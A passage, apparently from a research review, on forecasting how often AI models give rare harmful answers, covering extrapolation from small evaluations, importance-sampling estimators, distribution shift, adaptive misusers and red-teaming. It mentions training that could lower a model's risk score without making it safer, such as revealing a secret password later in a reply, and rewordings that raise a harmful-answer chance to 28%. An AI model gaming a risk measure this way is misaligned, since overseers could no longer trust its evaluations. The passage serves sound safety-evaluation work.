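| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

An evaluation of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably contain no failures. But a deployment with 100,000 queries is forecast to include one query that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely a model was to respond harmfully to the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten, though many of the probabilities being forecast were tiny. To save computation, most experiments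 measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can differ greatly from the probability of a harmful answer of any kind.

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that the line stays straight beyond the data, and that the evaluation includes the most dangerous kinds of query. The last assumption can easily fail. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment with a million queries will contain about 100.

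Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. This is worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported, and forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they understate the risk. The test covers one behaviour on one dataset, but its prompts came from real users, whereas Jones and colleagues had a language model write theirs.

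Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that this training could lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for example by teaching it to reveal the password later in its reply. The model did not do this when they checked.

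Other researchers have found ways to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute. Angell and colleagues sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and use importance weighting to correct for the change. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it counts any harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence. Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe variant, measure how often the bad behaviour occurs in blends where it is common, and extrapolate the trend to the original model.

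Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. They report that estimates from 30% of such rewordings accurately predicted the worst case among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so rewordings of the same request fell on both sides. Holding out whole requests would better test whether the forecast holds for untried requests.

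### What past conversations leave out

When a model gains a new ability, people start asking for things that would have been pointless to request before, and neither a larger sample of past conversations nor better extrapolation from them can supply those new conversations. For example, a model newly able to manage a company's accounts will encounter requests, documents and opportunities for misconduct that rarely occur in its predecessor's traffic. Williams and colleagues found that changes in conversations caused only modest errors, but they studied four models from the same series, GPT-5, and caution against assuming that the method would still work after a large jump in capabilities.

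A limited release can supply some of the missing conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests. They also suggest tracking elicitation probabilities during deployment so that a developer can update its forecast as new kinds of query arrive. But a limited release exposes some real users to the model before the developer has good evidence about those uses.

Determined misusers are a harder problem because they adapt. Someone who wants help with a weapon may give up after the old model refuses. A simulation that regenerates one reply can't show what that person would have tried next if the new model had partly answered. Careful misusers may also refuse to share their data, which removes them from OpenAI's sample.

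Developers therefore still need red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the model fail. It can reveal an attack that ordinary traffic would almost never contain. But as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. An attack that works for the red team might occur to nobody else, or might spread online within a day of release.
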